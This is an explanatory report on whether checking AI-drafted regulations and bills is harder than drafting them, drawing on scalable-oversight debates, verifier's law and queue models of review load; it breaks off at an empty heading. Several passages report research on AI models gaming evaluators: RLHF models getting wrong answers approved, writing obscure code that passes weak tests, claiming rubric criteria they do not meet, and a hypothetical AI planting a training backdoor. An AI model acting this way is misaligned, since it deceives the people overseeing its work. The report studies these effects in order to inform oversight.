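# Whether checking an action is harder than taking it in AI-assisted governance

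## What is compared when drafting is set against checking

Governments act mostly through written texts. A regulation, statute, procurement contract or legal brief takes effect because someone with authority issues, passes, signs or files it, and someone else has to read it and decide whether it should stand. The drafter is the person, office or AI system that produces the text. The checker is the reader who must decide, such as an agency lawyer, a legislator, a judge, an auditor, the other side in a contract or a journalist. In 2023 the California congressman Ted Lieu introduced a resolution that ChatGPT had written for him, which was unusual at the time. McQue's *Lawmakers are using AI to write laws. What could go wrong?* describes how ordinary the practice has since become. Lawyers, officials and AI researchers disagree about whether checking such texts is harder than producing them, partly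 because they compare different things.

In December 2025 a presenter at the US Department of Transportation asked staff for a topic the department might have to regulate, typed the keywords into Google's Gemini, and got back something that looked like a notice of proposed rulemaking, the public filing in which an agency sets out a planned regulation. One attendee told ProPublica that the document seemed to lack the rule itself, the text that goes into the Code of Federal Regulations. A reviewer who knows the format can spot that gap in a minute. If the rule had been there, producing the draft quickly would not have helped the reviewer determine whether the statute allows it, whether the studies behind it exist and support it, or what airlines or pipeline operators would do in response.

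Gemini is a large language model, a program that has learned from a large body of human writing and produces text by repeatedly predicting which words are likely to come next. In *Some First Principles on Large Language Model Capabilities and Federal Rulemaking*, Ascher (2026) points out that the plausibility of such text is only loosely related to its accuracy. This matters for checkers because they are used to taking polished writing as a sign of care.

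### Who drafts and who checks

A US federal regulation passes through an unusually long series of checks. An agency's specialists, economists and lawyers write a proposed rule, with a preamble explaining the operative text. The agency's legal office then reviews the draft. If the rule is significant, it next goes to the Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA), a unit of the White House budget office. OIRA examines the estimated costs and benefits and asks other departments for objections.

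Next the agency publishes the proposal in the Federal Register, the government's daily journal, and anyone may comment. The companies, state governments, advocacy groups and private citizens who comment are checking the agency's draft, but they are also drafting text that the agency must check. The agency has to read what they send and answer every significant point, and Ascher notes that a single rule might draw thousands of significant comments. Agencies already use AI to review comments. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention has a tool that classifies commenters as supporting a rule, opposing it or neutral, according to the Society of Environmental Journalists' *AI Push in Rulemaking Adds New Legal Risks for Federal Agencies*.

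The agency revises the rule, sends the package through OIRA again and publishes a final rule with its reasons. Courts then review the rule only if somebody sues. A judge decides whether the agency stayed within its statute, followed the required procedure and gave reasons good enough to satisfy the Administrative Procedure Act, which forbids "arbitrary" or "capricious" action. The judge works from the record that the agency compiled and does not normally redo the science. Challenging the use of AI itself is harder. In an abstract posted on Legal Theory Blog, *Dooling on Outside Helpers, Rulemaking, and the Presumption of Regularity* (2026), the law professor Bridget Dooling observes that agencies do not acknowledge AI use in specific rules, so a would-be litigant cannot tell which ones to challenge. Courts also apply a presumption of regularity, which means they assume that officials did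 their work properly until somebody shows otherwise.

A bill goes through fewer required steps. An aide, an intern or a lobbyist writes a first version. In many US legislatures, nonpartisan lawyers, often in an office named legislative counsel, put it into statutory language. Committees then amend it, members vote, and a governor or president signs or vetoes it. The law professor Ryan Calo told McQue that senior staff and then the members themselves vet first drafts. Monique Priestley, a Vermont state representative, said a lobbyist could hand AI-written language straight to a committee chair and it could pass without any lawyer having read it, though she knew of no case where that had happened.

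The parties to a contract check each other. One side's lawyer drafts it and the other side's lawyer marks it up, and both have reason to read closely because their clients' money is at stake. If the buyer is a government, a contracting officer signs the contract and an auditor may review it years later. The lawyer who signs a brief is often the one who wrote it, but the brief then goes to opposing counsel, who has an incentive to find mistakes, and to the judge and the judge's clerks. A late amendment to a long bill also has opponents, but it may reach a vote before any of them has read it.

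### What a checker may have to establish

"Checking" covers several jobs, and what would settle the matter differs from one to the next.

- The sources are real, and they support what the draft claims. An invented citation is an error of commission, a mistake present in the text. The checker can look up each citation in turn and knows when the list is finished.
- The text is lawful. Ascher draws a useful contrast here: an agency lawyer can decide whether a model was right that a rule fits the holding of one particular case, but would have a much harder time confirming that the rule fits all relevant precedent. A missing precedent is an error of omission, and nothing on the page gives it away.
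- Nothing is hidden in it. A hidden provision is a clause, or a combination of clauses, whose effect the people approving the text do not notice. To prove that there is one, a checker needs only a witness, meaning a single concrete item that settles the claim once somebody points it out. To be confident that there is none, the checker has to read everything, including the older laws that the text amends.
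- The effects will be as claimed. No amount of reading settles this, because the answer depends on how people and firms respond.

Much of the pessimism about checking concerns omissions. *Don't Believe the Hype* (Skerry, 2026), a memo for the advocacy group Public Citizen, argues that people reviewing an AI-built rulemaking record would have to verify every item and also look for critical information the model had missed. Skerry writes that this would likely take longer than having experts build the record themselves. The memo gives no timings, so this is a conjecture, and Public Citizen opposes any use of AI in rulemaking. Still, the reasoning is sound to a point, because a search for what is missing can come close to repeating the original work.

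### Three questions that people run together

This section asks whether a text's checking cost is lower than its drafting cost. Drafting cost is the skilled time and money needed to produce the text, and checking cost is the skilled time and money needed to decide, with stated confidence, whether it is acceptable. Computer scientists ask the same question about generation (producing a candidate answer) and verification (testing it). The answer matters a good deal in scalable oversight, the study of how people can supervise AI work that they could not reliably judge unaided.

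Ascher compares the effort of verifying a model's output with the effort of doing the underlying analysis by hand. This is a better baseline than a few minutes of machine time, against which almost any careful reading looks slow. Where verification would take about as much effort as the analysis, or more, he thinks agencies should not use the output at all. But even this baseline omits the checking that people do while they spend weeks writing a rule. Ascher quotes Dooling's remark that "[i]f you skip the writing, it’s easy to skip the thinking." Some of the hours that AI saves in drafting therefore go to checking, done by somebody who starts out knowing less about the text than its writer would.

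One comparison is between how much AI has reduced the work of drafting and how much it has reduced the work of checking, since it can reduce both. In The Economist's *Artificial intelligence is creeping into American lawmaking* (2026), Kent Roe, a South Dakota legislator, says he uses the chatbot Grok to refine first drafts of bills and to run what he calls a "constitutional stress test" on them. A British example gives hours for both the AI's work and the checking, although the AI was sorting text, not drafting it. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Governments Are Using AI To Draft Legislation. What Could Possibly Go Wrong?*, reports the UK government's claim that its Consult tool grouped more than 50,000 consultation responses into themes in around two hours, after which experts spent 22 hours checking. Checking took about eleven times as long as sorting, but the government still counts the exercise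 as a large saving over reading the responses by hand.

Whether the actual checkers have the time, tools and authority to keep up depends on institutions. A journalist can find a fault in a rule and publish it, but only a court can strike the rule down, and it has to wait for a lawsuit. The fear that executive branches with AI will outpace the legislatures and courts overseeing them is about this capacity to keep up, and it could prove right even if each text were easy to check.

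A convenient measure is the review load, which is the time needed to review incoming drafts divided by the time available to review them. The figures below are invented and assume an office with 250 hours a year for review.

| Situation | Hours to draft one text | Hours to check one text | Texts a year | Total checking hours | Review load |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 100 | 20 | 10 | 200 | 0.80 |
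| With AI, three times as many texts | 20 | 15 | 30 | 450 | 1.80 |
| With AI, same number of texts | 20 | 15 | 10 | 150 | 0.60 |
| With AI, same number, slower checks | 20 | 24 | 10 | 240 | 0.96 |

When the office receives 30 texts, checking one still takes less time than drafting one (15 hours against 20), and less than it did before AI. But total checking time has more than doubled, and the office can properly review only 16 of the 30. In the bottom row, checking a text takes longer than drafting it, but the office can keep up. AI has cut drafting time by 80% in all three later rows, yet the load ranges from 0.6 to 1.8.

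The comparison depends mostly on volume. If *n* texts arrive, each takes *c* hours to check and *T* hours are available, the load is *nc/T*. If *c* falls by a quarter, a one-third rise in *n* returns the load to its original level. A load above 1 may not produce a visible backlog, because reviewers can read less carefully. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough scrutiny, makes it easy for them to do this without noticing.

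### How much official drafting uses AI

AI use in government is rising quickly on every available count, but few of the counts isolate drafting. The US federal government's inventory lists 3,611 AI uses for 2025, up 105% from 1,757 in 2024, according to Global Government Forum's *Number of AI use cases in the US federal government* (2026). Agencies had deployed or piloted 1,818 of them. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* puts the rise at 69%. The two sources nearly agree on the 2025 total, so the difference probably comes from the 2024 total. Brookings also warns that agencies report their own uses and that some offices are unsure what to include. The inventory covers everything from data analytics to chatbots.

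Many people who work on legal texts now use AI. The Economist cites a National Conference of State Legislatures survey that found 44% of state legislative staff used AI in their work in 2025, up from 20% a year earlier. The State Bar of Texas' *Texas attorneys AI use more than doubled since 2024* (2026) reports that 62% of the state's lawyers use it, up from 30%. Legal research was the most common use, so these numbers do not show how many briefs or bills a model wrote.

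Two research teams have looked at the documents instead. For *Detecting undisclosed LLM-generated content in parliamentary texts* (2026), Suvanto, McGlinchey and colleagues trained a classifier on older parliamentary texts and AI-written versions of them, then ran it on recent texts. It flagged 2.1% of written statements to the UK Parliament in the first four months of 2026, and 6.5% of the motions that Swedish members tabled in the 2025–26 session up to mid-April. Before ChatGPT's release, the rate was close to zero in both countries. Counting any text with at least one flagged paragraph raises the UK figure to 15.5%, but the same method flagged 2.4% of statements from 2021, which were almost certainly false alarms. The team searched the texts for disclosures of AI use and found none.

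For *Government AI Use as a Monitoring Primitive*, Atkinson and O'Bryan (2026) ran a commercial detector, Pangram, over about 3,000 US and Chinese government documents. The average share of text flagged as AI-generated in the four US sources rose from near zero in 2021 to 5% in 2026, with a 95% interval of 1% to 11%. Most of that came from an Army journal and from news items by the defence research agency DARPA. They found no signal in the Federal Register, where rules are published. Pangram's maker part-funded the study, and Atkinson and O'Bryan call such detectors brittle.

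The Federal Register result is weak evidence against wholesale AI drafting of rules up to April 2026, when collection stopped. The 2026 sample held only 86 documents, chosen because they mentioned AI or related terms, and the collection included notices as well as rules. The researchers also cut long documents off at 50,000 characters, so the detector did not process the later parts of many lengthy rules. Nobody outside the agencies knows how many federal rules a model helped to write.

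## When checking is easier than making, in theory

Computer scientists have a precise version of the claim that checking is easier than making. Some AI researchers have used it to argue that people can supervise machines that outperform them, and others have replied that it supports much less. Their dispute is about AI oversight in general, but most of it also applies to bills and regulations.

### Puzzles that are slow to solve and quick to check

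A sudoku is a partly filled 9-by-9 grid. The solver has to complete it so that every row, column and 3-by-3 box contains each digit from 1 to 9. A hard one can take an hour to solve. Checking someone else's solution takes 27 short inspections (nine rows, nine columns and nine boxes) and a glance to confirm the original digits are still there.

Computer scientists call a method fast if, as the grid gets larger, its running time grows no faster than some polynomial in the problem's size *n*, such as *n*² or *n*³. Trying every combination of *n* yes-or-no choices takes 2ⁿ steps. For *n* = 60, that is about a billion billion steps, compared with 3,600 for *n*².

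P is the class of yes-or-no problems that a fast method can solve. NP is the class in which every "yes" answer has a certificate, which is extra information that lets a fast method confirm the answer. For the question "does this grid have a solution?", the certificate is a completed grid. Everything in P is also in NP, because anyone who can solve a problem quickly can check an answer by solving the problem again. Whether NP contains anything more has been an open question since Stephen Cook posed it in 1971. In a 2018 poll by the computer scientist William Gasarch, 88% of 124 respondents thought that it does. If they are right, some problems are hard to solve even though their solutions are easy to check.

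The definition of NP requires short certificates only for "yes" answers. If a grid has no solution, there is no completed grid to check, and nobody knows a general way to prove with a short certificate that no solution exists. Problems whose "no" answers have short certificates form a class called co-NP, and most researchers expect NP and co-NP to differ.

AI researchers use the phrase "generation-verification gap" more loosely. *The Future of Facts* (2026) distinguishes the computational gap from a factual one, which psychologists call the difference between recall and recognition. For example, it is easier to pick a name from a list than to remember it. Similarly, a lawyer who sees a precedent can often tell at once that it matters, even if she would never have thought of it. This helps her check the precedents a draft cites, but not find the ones it leaves out.

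Language models also make it easy to compare checking with the wrong task. *The Generation-Recognition Asymmetry* (2026) points out that producing text is easy for a model, but producing text that meets constraints is harder. A model can write forty pages in the style of a statute in a minute or so, but checking should be compared with writing forty pages that do what the sponsor wants, fit existing law and create no loopholes. Nobody knows whether the model has done that until someone checks the draft.

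### Leike's case for evaluation

Jan Leike's *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* (2022) bases a research plan on this asymmetry. Leike was working at OpenAI at the time on alignment, the problem of making AI systems do what people intend. He wanted AI systems to do much of the alignment research while people judged the results, which works only if evaluation is easier than generation. He argued that it is easier in most domains, and gave computational problems as the first of his examples.

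Chess spectators can usually tell who is ahead from the pieces left on the board, though few could play at the players' level. Buyers compare smartphones they could never build. An employer can't spend as many hours judging work as the employee spends doing it, but still decides whom to promote and fire. Leike reasons that if those judgments were worthless, firms that skipped them would be outcompeting the rest.

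He also gives figures for peer review at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference. By his estimate, writing a paper takes more than 1,000 hours and reviewing it takes about 12 (four reviewers at three hours each). In an experiment, separate committees judging the same papers agreed on 77% of the decisions to accept or reject. Two committees that each accepted a quarter of the papers at random would agree 62.5% of the time (0.75² + 0.25²). The reviewers clearly learned something in 12 hours, but agreement doesn't measure how many errors they missed, because both committees can overlook the same flaw.

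Leike himself listed exceptions to the claim that checking is easier than making. Writing your own signature is easier than judging whether a squiggle is yours. Most buyers of nutritional supplements have no laboratory to test whether a pill contains what its label claims, and poor products flood the market.

Two of Leike's other caveats apply more directly to official texts. The first is that a text written to deceive may be much harder to evaluate than an honest one. In his example, a malicious AI system plants a back door in another model just by controlling the random numbers used in training, and a human reviewer who doesn't know the trick misses it. The second is that evaluation is harder when the evaluator can't test the work. He concedes that if reviewers aren't allowed to run a suspect program, rewriting it from scratch could be easier than finding a hidden flaw. Legislators usually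 can't test a bill either, because they vote on it before it takes effect.

### Wentworth's objection

John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, objected to the first step of this reasoning. NP is by definition the class of problems whose solutions are easy to check. So if P and NP differ, it follows only that checking can be easier than solving *among problems that are easy to check*, and nothing follows about other problems.

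His counterexample is the halting problem. A program halts if it eventually stops instead of running forever. It is easy to write a program that halts, such as one that prints "hello" and stops. But no single procedure can correctly determine, for every program, whether it halts.

If such a procedure existed, we could build a program D that takes the text of any program and uses the procedure to find out whether that program would halt when given its own text as input. D then does the opposite, running forever if the answer is "halts" and stopping if the answer is "runs forever". When D is given its own text, whichever answer the procedure returns about D is wrong, so the procedure can't exist. A later result, Rice's theorem, extends this to every non-trivial question about what a program computes, as opposed to how its code is written. Leike cites the theorem in his caveat about programs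 that reviewers may not run.

Wentworth also argued that the everyday examples are a biased sample, because people outsource the jobs whose results they can judge, so those are the jobs that come to mind. He said reviewing a paper is easier than writing one only because nobody expects reviewers to catch every problem. If reviewers were put to death for missing an error, hardly anyone would feel competent to review. In his view, checking becomes hard when it has to work for every possible input, and especially when an adversary picks the input.

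A different kind of objection from the same debate is that some goals can't be written down as a test, however much computing power is available. For example, someone who wants the refrigerator that best serves her long-term values can't write down the test that the right refrigerator would pass. "Is this regulation in the public interest?" raises the same problem, and so, in part, does "Is this regulation reasonable?"

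### Sending the draft back

The most effective reply to Wentworth is that the halting example compares unequal tasks. The writer has to produce only one program and can pick an easy one, while the checker has to handle every program anyone could write. One reader of his argument gave the example of a sandpile. It is easy to make a pile more than six inches tall and easy to confirm that someone else has made one, unless theirs is 6.000001 inches tall. In that case, the checker can ask for a taller pile instead of finding a better ruler.

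A checker of programs can do the same by accepting only programs that contain no loops or that come with a proof of halting she can follow. Many of the programs she rejects would have halted. Leike accepts this drawback in a similar case. If an AI system writes code that depends on some number being prime and offers no evidence that it is, he would reject the code, even though the system may be right.

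A cooperative drafter can make a claim easier to check by passing on what he already knows. Take the claim that 8,633 is the product of two primes. A drafter can produce this number in seconds by multiplying 89 by 97. A checker who receives only 8,633 may have to try 24 primes before finding one that divides it, and with numbers of several hundred digits the search becomes hopeless. If the drafter also hands over the two factors, the checker needs only one multiplication and a quick test that each factor is prime.

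Rejection protects a checker only against texts she knows she doesn't understand, so the dangerous draft is one she wrongly believes she has understood. Defenders of checking add that a flaw that is hard to find is usually easy to confirm once someone points it out. One of them looked at results from a contest in which programmers hide malicious behaviour in innocent-looking C code, and found that laypeople could recognise the tricks fairly quickly after an explanation. Proposals to use AI critics or AI debate in oversight rely on this. It is a good argument that a checker can find a flaw, but it doesn't show that no flaws are left, because after each repair the text may still contain another one.

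### "Some" and "no" in a statute

The difference matters a great deal for legislation. In an invented bill of 400 clauses, clause 4 forbids the minister to spend more than £10 million from a fund without Parliament's approval. Clause 131 lets the minister "modify the application of this Act" during an emergency, and clause 252 lets the minister declare one.

A critic of a bill might claim that it lets the minister act without approval in some scenario. One example is enough to prove this, such as the minister declaring an emergency, modifying clause 4 and spending the money, and a committee can check the example by reading three clauses. To prove that no such scenario exists, the bill's sponsor has to rule out every possible one, including those that depend on older statutes the bill doesn't mention.

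Let *A*(*s*) mean "in scenario *s* the minister may act without approval". The critic claims that *A*(*s*) is true for at least one *s*, and the sponsor claims that it is false for every *s*. If the outcome depends on 20 yes-or-no facts, there are 1,048,576 scenarios.

A lawyer would argue that the minister's only power to spend comes from clause 4, that clause 4 requires approval above £10 million, and that nothing else can alter clause 4. Those three steps cover a million scenarios, so nobody would need to go through them one at a time. "No" claims therefore aren't always hard to check. Whether a short argument exists depends on the drafting, and in this bill clause 131 invalidates the third step. A drafter who wanted a checkable bill would leave clause 131 out, or add that it doesn't apply to clause 4.

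The comparison with NP is loose in one respect. Unlike a completed sudoku, which is either right or wrong, the critic's witness is an argument that the loophole exists, and a court might reject it by holding that "modify the application" doesn't cover a spending limit. The argument is still usually enough to justify redrafting the clause.

The burden of proof also matters. If a bill passes unless somebody finds a loophole, its opponents have to search for one, and a sponsor with something to hide benefits from making the bill long and obscure. If the sponsor has to show that there is no loophole, members can vote down anything they can't follow. In US courts, the presumption of regularity puts the burden on the challenger, at least for an agency's internal procedure.

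How much a partial check reveals also depends on the drafter. Careless drafters leave faults more or less at random, so a partial check is likely to find some if there are enough of them. Suppose 20 of the 400 clauses are faulty. A checker who reads a random 60 has about a 96% chance of finding at least one, which is enough to send the bill back. But an adversarial drafter needs only one bad clause, and the same checker has a 15% chance of finding it, or about 2% if the fault shows only when two clauses are read together. Real reviewers also don't read at random, so the drafter can put the bad clause where they look least.

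Whether checking is cheaper than drafting therefore has no single answer, even for one bill. For the claim that a bill contains no hidden power, it works out roughly like this:

| Drafter | If the checker must find the fault | If the drafter must show there is none |
|---|---|---|
| Careless | A partial read often exposes a bad draft, though it can't certify a good one | Gaps in the argument show up, and the checker returns the draft |
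| Cooperative | Cheap, because the drafter flags the doubtful clauses | Cheapest, because the drafter writes simple clauses and supplies the argument |
| Adversarial | Can cost more than the drafting did | The checker rejects whatever is obscure, and errs only if a false step looks clear |

Leike and Wentworth disagree in large part because they picture different cells of this table. Leike mostly has in mind a checker who may discard anything unsupported, while Wentworth has in mind one who must judge everything they receive.

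### Verifier's law and what AI drafts will get right first

The drafter's skill has been treated as fixed so far, but AI systems improve, and how easy a task is to check affects how fast they improve at it. In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* (2025), the AI researcher Jason Wei proposes what he calls verifier's law: the easier a task is to verify, the easier it is to train an AI system to do it, and AI will eventually solve every solvable task that is easy to verify.

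The mechanism is reinforcement learning. A model produces many answers, some check scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Wei names five properties that make a task suitable:

- people agree on which solutions are good;
- a check takes seconds;
- many checks can run at once;
- the score tracks real quality closely;
- the score ranks solutions instead of just passing or failing them.

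One of his examples is AlphaEvolve, a Google system that proposes solutions, scores them and refines the best. One problem it has worked on, finding the smallest hexagon that holds eleven unit hexagons, has all five properties.

Wei also gives examples of tasks that can be harder to check than to do. Fact-checking an essay may take longer than writing it, and anyone can propose a diet of bison and broccoli in a moment, but finding out whether it benefits people would take years.

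Drafting official documents involves both kinds of task. Software can confirm in seconds that a cross-reference points to an existing clause, that a defined term keeps its definition throughout, and that a citation matches a real case. Checking whether a rule will survive a lawsuit is harder, because lawyers disagree, the answer takes years, and most rules are never tested in court. By Wei's reasoning, AI drafts should improve first in ways that reviewers can see. The Transportation Department's Gemini draft, which apparently lacked the rule itself, fits this prediction, but one anecdote is weak evidence.

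The prediction probably holds only as a tendency, because the evidence for it partly reflects which benchmarks become popular. Wei observes that nearly all popular AI benchmarks of the past decade were easy to verify, that AI has solved most of them, and that a benchmark that is hard to verify would struggle to become popular. Researchers have therefore measured progress mostly where it is easy to measure, and progress elsewhere could seem slower partly because nobody recorded it. *three years of progress in 500 lines of code* describes how this might happen when a reader rejects every research idea below some standard. Successive models can keep getting closer to the standard while the reader still rejects all their ideas.

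Trainers and reviewers also differ in what they can check. An AI company can pay specialists to spend days on a sample of draft bills and train a model on their verdicts, so the model may improve in ways that a legislator with only an hour would never notice. Skills can carry over between tasks too. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) trained models on people's rankings of model answers. People preferred answers from a trained model with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to those from the original GPT-3, which has 175 billion. The trained models also became more truthful.

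Suppose the tendency holds anyway. To use invented numbers, a typical draft today might have ten faults that a reviewer would notice and ten that she would miss. A better model's draft might have one that she would notice and eight that she would miss. The total falls from 20 to nine, but the share she misses rises from half to almost 90%. If she judges the draft by the faults she finds, she will think it ten times better when it is only about twice as good.

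### Drafts optimized for approval

A more serious worry is that training a model on human approval could make the unseen faults worse. If people reward answers that look right, the model may learn to make wrong answers look right.

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested this. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the method Ouyang and colleagues used, one model learns to predict human ratings and another is trained to score well on those predictions. Wen and colleagues trained one model to answer questions about long passages and another to write programs, each with an automatic stand-in for human approval. They gave human evaluators three minutes to judge an answer or ten minutes to judge a program. Approval rose by 6 to 14 percentage points after training, while correctness barely changed. In one of the reading setups,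 evaluators accepted 65.1% of wrong answers, up from 41.0%. The programming model had learned to write code that was harder to read and that passed the simple tests evaluators tend to write.

The result is contested. In the ICLR Blogposts article *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Lukas Fluri, Aaryan Chandna and Micah Carroll report that the study's training code cut the passages so short that 86–88% of the questions became unanswerable. The reward model never saw the passages. When they supplied the full text, switched to a newer model and made some smaller changes, accuracy rose during training from 49% to 72% and the misleading behaviour disappeared. They reran only one of the three setups and didn't repeat the study with human evaluators. They accept that training on approval creates an incentive to mislead, but doubt that this experiment measures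 it.

When the researchers withheld the full passages again, the model learned almost nothing useful, and when they restored them, correct answers earned reward. A reviewer who reads a rule's preamble without the studies behind it resembles the reward model that never saw the passage, because she can judge whether an argument sounds right but can't check whether it is.

Better evidence comes from training against checklists, which is closer to how offices review documents. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) describes training a small model on medical and science questions. Each question came with a list of criteria, and a grading model decided which ones an answer met. With a weak grader, the trained model increasingly got credit it didn't deserve. By the end of the medical run, three stronger AI judges unanimously rejected 65% of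 the newly credited criteria, up from 39% near the start. With a strong grader, the figure stayed between 15% and 21%.

A strong grader didn't solve the whole problem, though. Judges who used the checklist preferred the trained model's medical answers on 85.8% of questions, but judges from the same three AI models preferred the untrained model's answers on 78.4% when they worked without it. After training, the model's answers scored 1.07 points higher for completeness on a seven-point scale, but 0.85 lower for factual correctness and 2.91 lower for conciseness.

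Mahmoud and colleagues suggest that the checklists themselves are the cause. About 90% of their weight rewarded an answer for containing something, and less than 9% depended on whether its claims were true or on what it left out. People can list what a good answer should include, but not every way it might mislead. As in the "some" and "no" problem, one passage is enough to confirm that a draft discusses small businesses, but someone has to check the whole text to confirm that nothing in it is misleading. *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026) reports a related weakness. Checking a candidate against a given standard is usually easier, but when language models have to write out the full set of acceptable answers themselves, they leave some out without any sign of the omission.

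The size of the effect is uncertain because the judges were all AI models, each setup had only one training run, and the link between the checklists' bias and the loss of quality is a correlation. The experiments did not involve drafting law, but an agency checklist for whether a draft considers alternatives, estimates costs and answers significant comments has the same bias towards what is present. Training a model to satisfy that checklist would also reward it for adding text.

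*RubricArmor* (2026) describes a method for finding and fixing defects in a checklist before training begins. *OPD Before RL* (2026) addresses a cruder trick, in which a model declares that its answer meets the criteria although the required explanation is missing, and the judge gives it credit. The researchers had a judge regrade such answers and quote the supporting text for each criterion, and they removed the credit if the quotation was missing or was only a heading. A human reviewer can apply the same test to a draft rule. It will expose a section that promises an analysis of alternatives and contains none, but if the analysis is there and wrong, the reviewer still has to discover that herself.

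## How cheap drafting loads the people who review

The more drafts a reviewer has waiting, the less time she can spend on each, and the fewer problems she is likely to find. In January 2026 Gregory Zerzan, general counsel of the US Department of Transportation, told colleagues that getting a draft rule out of Gemini shouldn't take more than 20 minutes. He wanted the department to go from an idea to a complete draft, ready for OIRA, in 30 days. He said "We want good enough" and "We're flooding the zone," according to meeting notes that ProPublica reviewed.

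### What the fast-drafting plans have produced

Even on Zerzan's figures, generating text takes only 20 minutes of the 30 days. The presenter at the department's December demonstration told staff that Gemini could do 80% to 90% of the work of writing regulations and they would do the rest. One employee took this to mean that their job would be proofreading. If the presenter was right, the same staff could finish five to ten times as many rules, and the lawyers and economists who review them would face the same increase in drafts. Meanwhile, the department has had a net loss of nearly 4,000 of its 57,000 employees since President Trump returned to office, including more than 100 attorneys.

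An earlier plan from the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the cost-cutting body that Elon Musk championed, went further. A leaked presentation, which the Washington Post reported on in July 2025, proposed using AI to help rescind half of all federal regulations by January 2026 and claimed this would save "93% of Man Hours". If that were literally true, a 100-hour job would take seven hours, and the same staff could produce 14 times as many proposals.

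Some of that saving came from assuming that people would check very little. Ascher and Lewis, in *Toward Minimum Administrative Law Standards for Agency Usage of AI*, note that DOGE allowed 12 minutes for a person to review each AI-generated proposal and 0.01 seconds for each public comment. If reading a comment takes a minute, an average of 0.01 seconds means a person reads one comment in 6,000. Ascher and Lewis, who work for the legal group Governing for Impact, argue that an agency reviewing proposals this way would have abdicated its duty to deliberate. They concede that the plan may be unrealistic. DOGE's former general counsel has written that agencies still need human lawyers and policy experts to do "substantial work" after using every available AI tool.

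The 93% figure is a projection on a slide, and nobody has published a result that matches it. The surge of proposals that DOGE expected to send to OIRA had not arrived when Ascher and Lewis wrote. A Transportation Department staff member told ProPublica that AI had helped draft one aviation rule, which was still unpublished in January 2026.

Since then, the department has published *Administrative Rulemaking, Guidance, and Enforcement Procedures* (2026), a final rule issued in April that reinstates procedural reforms the department had rescinded in 2021. On 3 June its road safety agency published 14 final rules to remove obsolete text from vehicle safety standards, according to Covington's *Federal Vehicle Safety at Midyear* (2026).

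Fourteen rules in a day have an ordinary explanation, though they may look like the promised flood. In April 2025, eight months before the Gemini demonstration, the department had asked the public which rules to cut, and deleting obsolete text takes less drafting than writing a new standard. It is not known whether Gemini was used for these rules. Some officials also doubt that the department is far ahead, and one technology official in the administration told ProPublica that the department's claim to be leading the way was "very much a marketing thing".

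### Longer waits or shorter reviews

Suppose the flood does come. Total checking time rises in proportion to the number of drafts, but waiting time rises much faster.

The simplest queue model has one reviewer who takes drafts in order of arrival. Drafts arrive at random, λ per hour on average, and a review takes *s* hours on average. The review load is ρ = λ*s*.

Let *p*ₙ be the share of the time that *n* drafts are in the office, counting the one under review. Over a long period the office goes from *n* drafts to *n* + 1 as often as it goes back. This means that λ*p*ₙ = *p*ₙ₊₁/*s*, so each *p*ₙ₊₁ is ρ times *p*ₙ, and the average number of drafts in the office comes to ρ/(1 − ρ). A new draft has to wait for all of these. The model also assumes that review times vary so much that even the draft on the reviewer's desk has *s* hours left on average. Therefore:

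average wait = ρ/(1 − ρ) × *s*

At a load of 80%, the average wait is 4 review times. If 15% more drafts arrive, the load rises to 92% and the average wait to 11.5 review times, almost three times as long. At a load of 100% or above, the queue keeps growing for as long as drafts arrive at that rate.

Real offices have several reviewers and handle urgent work first, and their review times may vary less. If every review took the same time, the waits would be half as long but would still almost triple, from 2 to 5.75 review times.

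The reviewer can avoid the longer wait by spending less time on each draft. The invented figures below assume that a proper review takes 10 hours and that the office starts with a load of 80%. The last column shows how short reviews must become to keep the average wait at 40 hours.

| Drafts arriving | Load at 10 hours a review | Average wait at 10 hours a review | Review time that keeps the wait at 40 hours |
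|---|---|---|---|
| Original number | 0.80 | 40 hours | 10 hours |
| 15% more | 0.92 | 115 hours | 8.9 hours |
| 20% more | 0.96 | 240 hours | 8.6 hours |
| Twice as many | 1.60 | Grows without limit | 5.5 hours |
| Three times as many | 2.40 | Grows without limit | 3.8 hours |

If the number of drafts rises by 15%, the office can either add about two working weeks to the average wait or spend 11% less time on each review. Most offices, particularly those with deadlines, will probably shorten reviews first, because doing so leaves no visible backlog. A long backlog may even be a sign that reviewers are still checking drafts properly.

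Losing reviewers raises a reviewing office's load, just as receiving more drafts does. The Transportation Department had a net loss of about 7% of its staff. If a reviewing office working at 80% load lost 7% of its reviewing time, its load would rise to 86%, and the average wait would rise from 4 review times to about 6.

### The House Office of the Legislative Counsel

The best-known complaint about AI drafts comes from the legislative counsel's office of the US House of Representatives. In August 2026 Owen Dahlkamp reported for Politico that congressional staff and outside groups were using ChatGPT and Claude to write legislation, and that the office could take longer to repair this text than to write a bill from scratch. The Next Web's *AI-drafted bills are swamping the House office that writes US laws* summarises his report and repeats the claim about repair time as fact. That claim came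 from one anonymous person who had advised the office on the technology, and nobody has published timings.

Warren Burke, who heads the office, made a more cautious claim in March 2026 testimony quoted by The Next Web. He wrote that "we are bracing for AI to expand our workload" in the near term. He added that text from outside the office often takes significantly longer to review and revise, whether a human or a computer produced it. This supports the idea that repairing AI drafts is slow, but lobbyists' drafts are slow to repair too.

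Repair could take longer than drafting a new bill because a new bill starts with the member telling the attorney what it should do and the attorney asking questions. TaxProf Blog's *AI Slop Floods Legislative Counsel After Decades of Declining Congressional Capacity* describes how Ward Hussey, the House's main tax drafter for much of the postwar period, questioned committee staff about their policy choices and the alternatives before drafting the statutory language.

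A finished AI draft has already made those choices, possibly without anyone noticing. Wade Ballou, who led the office from 2016 to 2024, told Politico that AI has trouble telling whether a pot of money should be a tax credit, a deduction, an exclusion or a grant. Another person described a bill that defines "State" as the 50 states, which excludes Washington, DC, and tribal nations from a programme. The attorney has to spot each choice, ask whether the member meant it and then change the text, including any wrong citations.

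If the attorney may discard the draft, dealing with it takes at most the time needed to see that it is hopeless, plus the time to write a new one. It can take much longer if the sponsor insists on keeping the original wording, or if the attorney discovers the worst problem only after days of work.

#### How much the workload has grown

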